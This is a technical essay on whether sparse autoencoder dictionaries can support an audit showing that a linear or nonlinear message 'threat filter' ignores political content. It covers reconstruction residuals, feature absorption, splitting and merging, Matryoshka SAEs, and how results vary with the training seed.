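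Larger dictionaries made their largest errors on the same passages as smaller ones. In the middle layers, with sparsity held fixed, the part of the residual that a linear function could not predict stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew. Engels and colleagues also put each part of the residual back into the model separately. Both parts improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the model was using both. These results don't show that the residual of a text embedding contains information about politics, but they make it hard to assume that the residual is empty.

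Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, studied a category much closer to the threat filter's. They trained linear probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chatbot. Some prompts included jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around the chatbot's refusals. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On prompts like those in training, a probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the full activation. On new kinds of prompts and jailbreaks, the gap was 0.048, more than 25 times as large. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced that gap only to 0.039. An auditor who had tested only familiar prompts would have concluded that the residual held almost nothing relevant.

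For at least one category, the residual is more informative than the reconstruction. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* tests whether a model's activations reveal that a document was in its fine-tuning data. Detectors trained on the residual beat detectors trained on the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and SAE, from six architecture families. Differences in document length or vocabulary did not explain the result. An auditor who ablated every latent related to memorized documents would have left much of the evidence in the residual.

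The residual is also likely to contain information about specialized subjects. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares a general-purpose SAE with SAEs trained on clinical text. On that text, the general SAE left more linear structure in the residual, some of which the clinical SAEs captured as latents. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) suggests that an auditor could search the residual by training a second SAE on it for a chosen subject. With political messages, this might reveal political latents that the first dictionary missed. But the second SAE also leaves a residual, so finding no political content this way wouldn't rule it out.

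A small residual doesn't guarantee that the dictionary has found the right concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data built from known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe on the whole representation predicted how far the model would misjudge a particle's direction, with an AUROC of 0.925, although no single latent passed the tests for that property. Any linear head could have used this information, but an auditor reading only the list of latents would have missed it.

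### Nonlinear heads

Some filters use a small neural network as the head. A nonlinearity in the head before the final sigmoid prevents the auditor from splitting the score cleanly into contributions. The sigmoid itself doesn't cause this problem, because the auditor can work with the score before it.

Let p be the activation of a political latent and t the activation of a latent for angry language, and suppose the score is ReLU(p + t − 3). A calm leaflet has p = 2 and t = 0, so its score is 0 with or without the political latent. An angry speech has p = 2 and t = 2, so its score is 1, and ablating the political latent lowers it to 0. An auditor who tested only calm leaflets would wrongly conclude that politics had no effect. With a linear head, w·dᵢ gives the effect of each unit of latent i's activation on the score of any message, but no single number does that here because the effect of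 p depends on t.

Ablating latents one at a time can also miss an effect. Suppose the score is the larger of two political activations, p₁ and p₂, and both are 2 for a given message. Ablating either one leaves the score at 2, so an auditor who tests them separately will find no effect, even though the whole score comes from politics. Ablating all the political latents together would lower the score to 0 and reveal the effect on that message, but it wouldn't show what happens on others.

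Normalization is an easily overlooked nonlinearity. Suppose the dictionary describes embeddings before the filter scales them to length 1, and a message has w·x = 6 and ‖x‖ = 2. After scaling, w·x becomes 3. Removing a political component of length 1.2 that is at right angles to w and to the rest of the embedding leaves the unscaled w·x at 6 but reduces the length to 1.6, so the scaled value rises to 3.75. The political latent therefore lowers the score even though w·dᵢ = 0.

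Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how far the effects of latents in a language model depart from a simple sum. For each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents while keeping the residual fixed, and recorded the change in the model's behavior. They then calculated the share of the variation that the sum of the latents' individual effects left unexplained. They prove that this share is zero if the rest of the model is linear apart from a constant. In practice, the typical unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behavior, though it was often small, such as about 2% for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. Accounting for pairs of latents improved the predictions in all 18 main comparisons.

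This suggests that adding up separate effects is often a good approximation. It might be even better for a filter, whose head is simpler than most of a language model. But a single exception would disprove a claim of "never", and there are too many combinations to test, since forty political latents have about a trillion subsets.

Attribution methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients divide a nonlinear model's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the total. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for even moderately rich classes of model, users cannot conclude from these shares that they would predict the model's response to a changed input better than random guessing, unless they make strong additional assumptions. A share of zero for politics would therefore be poor evidence of invariance, which is the claim that the model's output would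 stay the same if the politics in the input changed.

Kůr and colleagues give a guarantee for smooth nonlinear cases. The fidelity bound still holds with a suitable Lipschitz constant, and a second bound uses the curvature of the function that maps activations to the score to limit how far the contributions can be from adding up. In their test with a nonlinear decoder, that limit was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, too loose to be of much use to an auditor.

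### Why not read the head directly?

One could object that the dictionary adds nothing when the head is linear, because the auditor already has w and b and can compute any message's score exactly. The dictionary contains no information about the filter's weights, and the hardest premise restates the original question.

This objection to the proof is right, but the dictionary can still help find test cases. The auditor can rank latents by their contributions to the score to get a list of named concepts that raise it. If a latent for funerals and burials is near the top, the auditor can write political messages with burial metaphors, like "We will bury them at the polls", which a test set made from campaign leaflets might not contain.

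Smith and colleagues had this kind of success with their own data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless prompts included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have learned to detect punctuation. They corrected the data and doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites earlier work in which SAE latents helped researchers find and remove bias in classifiers.

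Simpler methods may work as well. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also reports that baselines without an SAE performed similarly at finding such accidental patterns. In one baseline, which Smith and colleagues describe, researchers run a linear probe over a large body of text and read the highest-scoring examples. The auditor could do the same with the threat filter, scoring a few million unlabelled messages and reading the political ones near or above the threshold. It would make sense to try both this and an SAE, since either could lead to a pair of messages that refutes invariance.

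## How splitting, merging and absorption break the argument

The argument holds only if the political latents are active on every political message and everything else is free of politics. Sparse training often produces dictionaries that meet neither condition, even when the labels look sensible and the reconstruction is perfect. Three common causes are splitting, where one concept spreads over several narrower latents; merging, where one latent carries several concepts; and absorption, where a general latent stays off on some of its own examples because a more specific latent carries its direction for them.

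### Exact definitions

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines such patterns in terms of sets. A concept C is the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent's activation set A is the set of inputs on which its activation is above zero.

Splitting relates a small dictionary to a larger one. A broad latent with activation set A has split if the larger dictionary has narrower latents that together cover about the same inputs and hardly overlap:

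A ≈ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aᵣ, with Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ ≈ ∅ for i ≠ j

For example, a "politics" latent might become "elections", "taxes" and "protest".

Absorption needs a hierarchy, in which every member of a child concept also belongs to a parent concept. If all messages about protests are political, protest is a child of politics, and the latent for politics should be active on all of them. Absorption occurs when it is inactive on some:

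P(C_child \ A_parent) > 0

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term "absorption" and uses it more narrowly. Under its definition, a more specific latent must also supply the direction that the general latent leaves out. This condition matters because a latent can be inactive for other reasons, such as when the model hardly represents the concept in that input.

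In the simplest case of merging, an activation set contains two unrelated concepts:

C₁ ⊆ A and C₂ ⊆ A, with C₁ ∩ C₂ = ∅

But a filter's score also depends on directions, which these sets don't describe. A latent can be active on exactly the right messages while its decoder direction d includes some of another concept. This is also merging, and it makes the latent's weight, w·d, misleading to the auditor.

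Some merging is unavoidable in a dictionary with ReLU latents. Each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if it is active at two points, it is also active everywhere between them. If a non-political message lies between two political ones in embedding space, no ReLU latent can be active on both political messages and inactive on the non-political one. More generally, Zhang and colleagues prove that, roughly, a single ReLU latent can pick out a concept exactly only if the smallest convex region around the concept's members doesn't intersect the smallest convex region around everything else. In SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, the set of points where a latent is active can be more complicated, because it also depends on the activations of other latents.

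### Why sparse training favors absorption

Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, which measure how political a message is, how much it is about protest and how angry it sounds. We write p, c and t for the unit vectors along these axes. If protests are always political, a calm message about a protest has the embedding p + c.

An auditor would like a dictionary with a "political" latent along p and a "protest" latent along c. Both have activation 1 on this message, so the sparsity penalty applies to a total of 2. Another dictionary gives the "protest" latent the direction p + c and keeps the "political" latent off whenever "protest" is on. It reconstructs the message just as well with a total activation of 1. If the designer requires all directions to have length 1, the "protest" activation has to rise to √2, or about 1.41, which is still less than 2.

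Chanin and colleagues prove that training can move toward the cheaper dictionary gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full):

- The "political" latent has activation ReLU((p − δc)·x) and direction p.
- The "protest" latent has activation ReLU(c·x) and direction c + δp.

On the message p + c, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

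This is exact for every δ. A political message without protest also comes out right, because its activations are 1 and 0. The average total activation is

P(political and protest) × (2 − δ) + P(political without protest)

This falls as δ rises, so within this family of dictionaries the training objective is lowest at full absorption. The result requires only that protest messages sometimes occur.

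SAEs that keep the k largest activations have no such penalty, but absorption still improves their reconstruction. If one latent encodes what would otherwise take two, another latent can use the freed place among the k. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained a small SAE of this kind on artificial data.

Their main toy model has four features, whose directions are at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 is present in 25% of inputs, and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned all of them perfectly. Chanin and colleagues then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, and changed nothing else. The latent for feature 0 kept the right direction but stayed off whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 learned the sum of both directions. The latents for the other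 two features stayed correct. By the formula above, full absorption at these frequencies lowers the average total activation of the latents for features 0 and 1 from 0.30 to 0.25.

Absorption can also be partial. When feature 0 varied in strength, its latent activated at 1.00 on feature 0 alone but at only 0.22 when feature 1 was also present, and it turned off completely when feature 0 was somewhat weaker. An auditor who ablated such a latent would see less than a quarter of the true effect. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. When 5% of feature 1's occurrences came without feature 0, the general latent's activation still fell to 0.67 on inputs with both features.

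### Three filters that pass an audit

The same three coordinates show how each pattern can mislead an auditor. Suppose the filter flags a message if w·x exceeds 0.4, with all constants omitted.

**Absorption.** Let w = (0.5, 0, 0), so that the filter responds to politics and nothing else. The message p + c scores 0.5 and the filter flags it. With full absorption, the "political" latent is off on this message, so ablating it changes nothing. The "protest" latent, with direction p + c, contributes the entire 0.5. An auditor with a test set of protest messages might wrongly conclude that the filter ignores politics and responds to protest.

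The auditor could have avoided this mistake by reading the weight, because w·d for the "political" latent is 0.5 whether the latent is on or off. Ablating the latent on a plain campaign leaflet, where it is active, would also have worked. A nonlinear head has no fixed weight to read, so the auditor would need such a leaflet in the test set.

**Merging.** Let w = (0.5, 0, −0.5), so that politics raises the score and an angry tone lowers it. A head could learn this if most angry messages in its training data were harmless venting. Suppose also that most political messages in the dictionary's training data were angry, and that the dictionary has a single latent along p + t, which the auditor calls "political". The head's weight on this latent is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so ablating it changes no score.

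A calm political message, p, nevertheless scores 0.5 and gets flagged. Its closest reconstruction is ½(p + t), which leaves a residual r = ½(p − t). The residual contributes w·r = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the entire score, so an auditor who computed w·r for this message would find the problem. An angry speech, p + t, is reconstructed exactly and leaves no residual, so an auditor who tested only angry speeches would miss the problem.

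**Splitting.** Let w = (0, 0.5, 0), so that the filter responds only to protest. The dictionary has one latent along p, which is active on political messages that aren't about protest, and another along p + c, which is active on those that are. The auditor sees campaign slogans among the first latent's strongest examples, names it "elections", and puts it on the list of political latents. The auditor names the second latent "protest" and leaves it off the list. The message p + c scores 0.5, but the "elections" latent has a weight of zero, ablating it has no effect, and the residual is zero.

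| | Absorption | Merging | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged message | p + c | p | p + c |
| Latent on the auditor's list | "political", along p | "political", along p + t | "elections", along p |
| Premises that fail | Coverage, no effect, nothing elsewhere | Nothing elsewhere | Coverage, nothing elsewhere |
| Weight of that latent | 0.5 (caught) | 0 (missed) | 0 (missed) |
| Effect of ablating it on this message | 0 (missed) | 0 (missed) | 0 (missed) |
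| Residual's share of the score | 0 (missed) | 0.5 (caught) | 0 (missed) |

An auditor can catch the splitting case only by reading the weights of latents that are *not* on the list. The "protest" latent has a weight of 0.5, so the auditor has to decide whether protest counts as political. With thousands of latents, many with nonzero weights for legitimate reasons, the auditor has to make many such decisions.

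Whether a dictionary shows absorption depends partly on what people call its latents. The dictionary is the same in the absorption and splitting cases, with one latent along p, which is off for protests, and another along p + c. If the auditor names the first latent "political", it has gaps in its coverage, and we call this absorption. If the auditor names it "elections", the name roughly matches what the latent detects, and we call this splitting.

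Merging can also make a filter appear to respond to politics when it doesn't. Suppose the "political" latent has direction p + 0.3t and the filter responds only to anger, with w = (0, 0, 0.5). The latent's weight is 0.15, although adding politics to a message without changing its tone leaves the score unchanged.

### The latent that misses "short"

These examples use invented dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real ones, using a concept that leaves no room for disagreement, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. They gave the model a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter it had to supply, and examined its activations at the new word.

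No SAE had latents that matched linear probes trained to read the first letter from the same activations. The results depended heavily on L0, the average number of active latents per token. When L0 was low, the best latent for a letter tended to give few false alarms but miss many words, and when L0 was high, it tended to miss fewer words but give more false alarms. Misses are the more serious problem for an auditor because they break coverage.

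Latent 6510, in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it was active on every S-word except "short". The probe detected the first letter of "short", and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active on that word instead.

Latent 1085 appears to be about a single word, but its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. Its activation was about five times as large, presumably compared with latent 6510's activation on other words, since 6510 was off on "short". These differences roughly cancel, so latent 1085 supplied about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent, 6510, normally would.

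Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used this component. They ablated each latent in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the wrong letters. Ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while ablating any other latent had an effect well below 0.5. They repeated the test after removing the probe's direction from latent 1085, so that ablation removed the rest of the latent but left that component in place. The effect nearly disappeared, so the model was getting the letter S from the small part of latent 1085 that its label doesn't describe.

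An auditor who read the labels of both latents would probably have listed only 6510 as a latent for the letter S. Looking at 6510's most activating examples wouldn't have helped, because they leave out the words on which the latent should be active but isn't.

### How common absorption is

To measure absorption across many SAEs, Chanin and colleagues first had to account for ordinary splitting. In one SAE, the letter L had one latent for lowercase words and another for uppercase words. They don't regard this as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to find. To identify groups of split latents, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on, adding a latent to the group only if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

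They then took the words on which the entire group was inactive although the probe got the letter right. They counted a word as absorbed if it met two conditions:

- The latent with the largest ablation effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction.
- Its effect was at least 1.0 larger than that of the runner-up.

The absorption rate is

number of absorbed words / number of words starting with the letter that the probe classifies correctly

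Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they say a wide range of other values would give similar results. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and a smaller number they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates.

They think these rates are underestimates. The measure ignores cases where the general latent is only weakly active, as in partial absorption, or where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later position in the text, so ablating at the original word has little effect.

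Zhang and colleagues later examined 36 other SAEs for the same model on about 169,000 tokens. Instead of ablation, they used a simpler criterion, which requires another latent to supply at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe's direction. Among SAEs that keep only the k largest activations, the widest, with about 65,000 latents, had absorption rates of 22% to 32% when 20 to 40 latents were active. No SAE of this type exceeded 2.4% when 160 or more were active. SAEs with a sparsity penalty reached at most 7.8%, but this was because the sparsest of them had no good latent for most letters, which left little to absorb.

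Their results also suggest that absorbing latents are hard to find from their labels. Of 7,067 absorbing latents, none was even roughly a subset of the general latent it replaced, and about half of the tokens that activated them didn't start with the letter. An auditor who looked only for subtopics of the category, such as protest within politics, could therefore miss them. In one SAE, the general latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents absorbed 486 of these, and a single latent for the letters "st" accounted for 306. That latent was also active on "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens started with S.

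A dictionary for the messaging platform could have a latent for crowds, active on football matches and festivals as well as marches. If this latent carried the political direction for marches, an auditor searching the labels for political subjects would miss it. There might be many such latents. In the widest SAE with 40 active latents, a letter had about 79 absorbing latents on average, most of them for particular words or word stems, often along with translations.

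Many misses had nothing to do with absorption. The general latents often missed Indonesian verbs, for example, though other latents had absorbed hardly any of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute these misses to the model itself, which represents the first letters of these words only weakly. A political latent might similarly miss messages in a language that the embedding model handles badly. A filter trained on such messages could still respond to them, so the auditor can't ignore them, but searching for absorbing latents wouldn't help.

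### Why dictionaries merge concepts

Keeping more latents active reduces absorption, but Zhang and colleagues found that this leads to merging. In their widest SAE, when a more specific latent was active, the general latent was also active with probability 0.41 with 40 active latents, 0.91 with 160 and 0.99 with 640. But with 640, a typical "first letter" latent was active on at least half of the words for each of about nine letters. It rarely failed to activate on words beginning with its own letter, but its activation no longer identified that letter.

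A latent that looks specific can also combine several concepts. A meta-SAE, a second SAE that decomposes the decoder directions of the first, can show this. Chanin and colleagues describe an example by Bussmann and colleagues, whose meta-SAE split an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". A latent for a well-known senator might contain a political direction, so the auditor should look for politicians' names as well as political topics.

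*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) explains why training mixes concepts when a dictionary has too few latents. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent, and 30% of messages are political without protest (p), 10% are about political protests (p + c) and the rest contain neither concept. If the latent's direction is p, it reconstructs the 30% perfectly and misses c in the 10% about protests, for an average squared error of 0.10. If its direction is p + 0.3c, it gets every political message slightly wrong, but the average error falls to about 0.07. Squared error penalizes a few large mistakes more than many small ones, so training produces the mixture, which the paper calls feature hedging.

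The mixture can also be negative. When two features in the toy model seldom occurred together, the latent for one acquired a negative amount of the other. Increasing the sparsity penalty didn't prevent this, because a negative component doesn't make the latent active more often. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the dictionary's fixed offset included the missing feature at a strength of 0.2, equal to its frequency. A common concept without a latent can thus end up partly in the offset, which the auditor may dismiss because it is the same for every message. The rest of the concept is in the residual.

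Absorption happens when the dictionary has latents for both concepts, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows, while hedging gets worse as the dictionary shrinks and happens when one of the concepts has no latent.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to an existing SAE and continued training. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should shift along the new one's. The researchers subtracted the shift along 64 random directions and the changes from further training without new latents. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 and found hedging in every SAE. It was much more severe at widths of 4,096 and below.

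By that standard, the dictionaries that O'Neill and colleagues trained on scientific abstracts are narrow, although abstracts on one subject probably contain fewer concepts than the general text a language model processes.

Having enough latents doesn't prevent merging if too few of them can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with five features, of which an average of two were present in each input. With an average of two active latents, the SAE learned every feature correctly. They then lowered the average to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents mixed in positive amounts of features correlated with their own and negative amounts of features that seldom occurred with their own.

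In a larger version with 50 features, 11 of them present on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs with 5, 11 and 18 active latents. The SAE with 11 was correct. The one with 18 still had many correct latents, but in the one with 5, every latent was a mixture of features. That mixed dictionary had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary with the correct directions that was also limited to 5 active latents. They also prove that when too few latents are allowed to be active, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the expected error, so training that starts near it will move away from it.

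An auditor who chooses between two dictionaries by how well they reconstruct embeddings may therefore reject the one with the right concepts if both allow too few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most commonly used SAEs allow too few. The right number for a collection of messages is unknown, and it probably varies from one message to the next. An SAE that always keeps 32 latents may have too many for "see you at eight" and too few for a long complaint about the council.

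### From tokens to whole messages

The main measurements of absorption and hedging come from language model activations at individual tokens, so we can't infer from the rates for first letters how often a dictionary of whole-message embeddings would miss politics.

The mechanisms should still apply, because the proofs don't depend on where the vectors come from. Absorption requires hierarchical concepts and a training method that favors fewer active latents, while hedging requires correlated concepts and too few latents. The concepts in political messages easily meet the requirements of hierarchy and correlation. A message also usually contains more concepts than a single word does, so more of them may compete for a fixed number of active latents.

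Zhang and colleagues tested whole-text embeddings for merged and missing concepts, but not for absorption. They split Yelp reviews into sentences, gave each sentence its review's star rating and embedded it with text-embedding-3-small. For each rating, they looked for the most specific latent active on at least 70% of that rating's sentences, excluding latents active on more than half of all sentences. Across 78 SAEs that keep the k largest activations, no such latent existed in 38% of cases. In another 40%, the latent was nearly the same as the one for a different rating. In 63 SAEs with a sparsity penalty, the figures were 56% and 19%.

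Star ratings are a hard test because neighboring ratings are similar, and because a sentence such as "We arrived at seven" gets one star if the rest of the review is angry. Politics may be easier to separate. But given these numbers, an auditor has little reason to assume that a category people find useful will have its own latent.

Grouping latents into the feature families that O'Neill and colleagues found in text embeddings could miss some political latents. Those families link latents that are often active together, whereas an absorbing latent is active on inputs where the general one is off. Under full absorption the two might never be active together, so the method would leave out the latents that the auditor most needs to find.

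A more direct search is possible with a variant of the absorption measure that Chanin and colleagues propose, which needs neither ablation nor a spelling task. The auditor trains a linear probe for politics on the embeddings and takes its direction, v. For each political message on which every latent on the list is off, the share of the political direction that latent i supplies is

aᵢ(dᵢ·v) / (x·v)

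For the message p + c in the absorption example, v is p, and the "protest" latent supplies all of it. The auditor can add such latents to the list and repeat the search. If no latent supplies much of the direction, the political content is probably in the residual or spread over many latents. But the search needs messages that people have labelled as political, and it can only find gaps that those messages expose. If the sample has no messages about marches, the search will miss a "crowds" latent that carries their political content.

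## Whether a better dictionary closes the gaps

Splitting, merging and absorption result from how people train dictionaries, so better training might remove them. To support a negative claim, a dictionary would have to capture everything political in an embedding in latents that the auditor has listed as political. The verdict on the filter also couldn't depend on accidents of training, such as the random seed, because retraining the dictionary doesn't change the filter.

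### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to reduce absorption. As Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a single autoencoder contains several dictionaries nested inside one another. The smallest uses only the first few latents, the next adds some more, and the largest uses all of them. Training minimizes the sum of their errors,

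Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. The early latents therefore have to reconstruct the embedding without help from the more specific ones that come later.

If the smallest dictionary has only a "political" latent along p, its error on the earlier calm protest message, p + c, depends on whether that latent is active. If it is, the dictionary reconstructs p but not c, and the squared error is 1. If a "protest" latent has absorbed the message, the "political" latent is off, the dictionary reconstructs nothing, and the squared error is 2. This extra error penalizes absorption, and an ordinary SAE has no such penalty.

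Unfortunately, the same term rewards merging, because the small inner dictionaries have the same incentive to mix concepts as any other narrow dictionary.

According to Martin-Linares and Ling, Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had substantially less absorption and splitting than other designs but required extra computation. They do not describe the problems as solved, because latents could still be redundant or composite and could differ between training runs.

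Their own variant is designed to find a core of latents that stay useful across repeated training. They score each latent in the smallest dictionary by its activation times the gradient of the language model's next-token loss, which estimates how much the latent matters to the model's predictions. They keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score, freeze those latents' encoder weights, and retrain everything else from scratch. After seven cycles with about 65,000 latents, 197 had been selected in both of the last two cycles. Dictionaries built around this core did better on several benchmarks.

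This core is of limited use to an auditor. It excludes any latent that hardly affects next-word prediction, even one that the threat filter weights heavily. New dictionaries also inherit the frozen encoder weights, so their agreement on the core comes partly from sharing those weights.

### Larger dictionaries

Earlier studies found more absorption in wider dictionaries. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this trend reverses if the dictionary keeps growing and has enough active latents. They assume that every embedding is exactly a sparse sum of fixed directions, which they call atoms. Under this assumption, they prove that growing dictionaries recover more and more of the most frequent atoms, including general concepts that had seemed to disappear.

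They tested the idea on embeddings of whole texts, so their results are more relevant to the threat filter than most. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts, using two large embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger one. One of their examples is the latent that best detects text beginning with "a". The table gives its recall, the share of cases on which it is active, for four two-letter beginnings.

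| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, more specific latents replace the general latent in most cases, and in the last row the general latent returns. The largest dictionary also had 128 active latents per text instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues raised the smaller dictionaries to 128, the dip disappeared, so excessive sparsity was probably the main cause.

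But more active latents are not always better. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which an SAE that keeps the k largest activations recovered 98.4% of the true features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. The auditor doesn't know the right k for real messages.

Even the largest dictionary in the table missed 7% of the "ap" cases, and the researchers needed labelled examples to find that out. Their theorem also makes no promise about rare concepts. It guarantees recovery of atom i in a dictionary of size m if

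pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many atoms. Simulated dictionaries recovered far more than the guarantee, but a filter's reaction to parish council elections could still depend on an atom too rare to be among them.

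A version of the theorem for hierarchies, where a child concept always comes with its parent, guarantees that each concept has a latent that is active on the right inputs, but it doesn't fully determine the latents' directions. We can write the protest message p + c as 1·p + 1·c or as 2·p + 1·(c − p), and the "political" and "protest" latents are active on the same messages in both cases. Suppose the filter responds to both concepts, with w = (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the "protest" latent has the direction c − p, its weight is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and ablating it changes no score. Yet a protest message scores 1.0 and other political messages score 0.5. An auditor testing for blindness to protest would find a latent with perfect coverage, no effect and no residual, and would wrongly conclude that the filter is blind to it. The "political" latent carries the effect of protest, because its activation doubles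 on protest messages.

### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Training starts from random weights, so different runs can produce different dictionaries. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose (2025) found as few as 30% of the latents in large SAEs were shared between runs on the same data. This is compatible with the 70% that Peng and colleagues found, because they looked for matches to a small dictionary's latents in larger dictionaries, which offer more candidates, and the latents that persisted tended to be the common ones. Rarer latents may well vary from run to run.

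Brzozowski and Chung trace part of the instability to a loose connection between the encoder and the decoder. Let eᵢ be the encoder weights of latent i. They found that eᵢ·dᵢ is close to 1 for many latents in ordinary SAEs but near zero for a substantial fraction, which tend to be harder to interpret. Aligned training forces

eᵢ·dᵢ = 1

for every latent, so that adding one unit of dᵢ to an embedding raises the latent's input by exactly one unit. In ordinary SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of latents were dead, meaning they never activated. Aligned training reduced this to almost none, improved reconstruction, and made the decoder directions from different seeds more similar.

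The constraint doesn't prevent absorption, however. In the gradual absorption model, the products for the "political" and "protest" latents are (p − δc)·p and c·(c + δp). Both equal 1 for every degree of absorption δ, so a fully absorbed dictionary satisfies the constraint just as a correct one does. The sparsity penalty that Brzozowski and Chung use, which multiplies each activation by the length of the latent's direction, still favors absorption.

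Similar directions also don't ensure that the same latents are active. Suppose a dictionary has latents along p, c, p + ½c and ½p + c. One encoder could represent the message p + c with the latents along p and c. Another could use ⅔ of each of the other two:

⅔(p + ½c) + ⅔(½p + c) = p + c

Both encoders use two latents and reconstruct the message exactly, but only one activates the latent along p. This is a small case of an impossibility theorem in Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. If someone retrained the encoder but kept the same dictionary, an auditor could find that the coverage of a "political" latent had changed.

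### When two trainings must agree

Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent trainings on unlimited data must give almost the same directions and almost the same activations, apart from the order and signs of the latents. They prove that this happens under four conditions:

- **Good reconstruction.** The error is small on almost every input.
- **Distinct directions.** Take any two inputs and pool their active latents. For any activations of the pooled latents, (1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖², where δ is small. This stops different activations from producing nearly the same vector, as they did in the example with four latents.
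- **Varied combinations.** Each latent is sometimes the only one that two inputs share, and no two latents always occur together.
- **Varied strengths.** Within each combination, the activations vary enough to fill out a region instead of lying on a thin surface.

After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. They found that the original version of the last condition was too weak for the proof, and replaced it.

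If every protest message is political and activates both latents, any two messages that share the "protest" latent also share the "political" one, so a correct dictionary fails the requirement of varied combinations. A fully absorbed dictionary can pass, because its "political" latent is off on protest messages. Independent runs could therefore agree on a dictionary that has the gap the auditor is worried about. Nelson and colleagues say that their conditions don't show that an SAE has found the true concepts, or that its stability extends beyond the training distribution.

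On real activations, separate training runs agreed much less than an audit would need. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on Pythia-160M, a small language model. With the usual method, matched directions from two runs had an average cosine of 0.81, but only about 23 of the 40 latents active in one run had an active counterpart in the other. Allowing negative activations raised this to about 31. A more powerful encoder gave the best reconstruction, but only about 22 latents had an active counterpart. On artificial data, the same design had agreed almost perfectly across runs.

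Suppose a "campaigning" latent has a weight of 0 in one dictionary and 0.3 in another trained with a new seed. With a linear head, both weights are exact, so the latents must have different directions. The weight of 0 therefore can't establish how the filter treats campaign messages. The auditor should use the latent with the 0.3 weight to write test messages and run them through the filter. If their campaigning content changes the score, the filter isn't blind to campaigning, despite the weight of 0 in the first dictionary.

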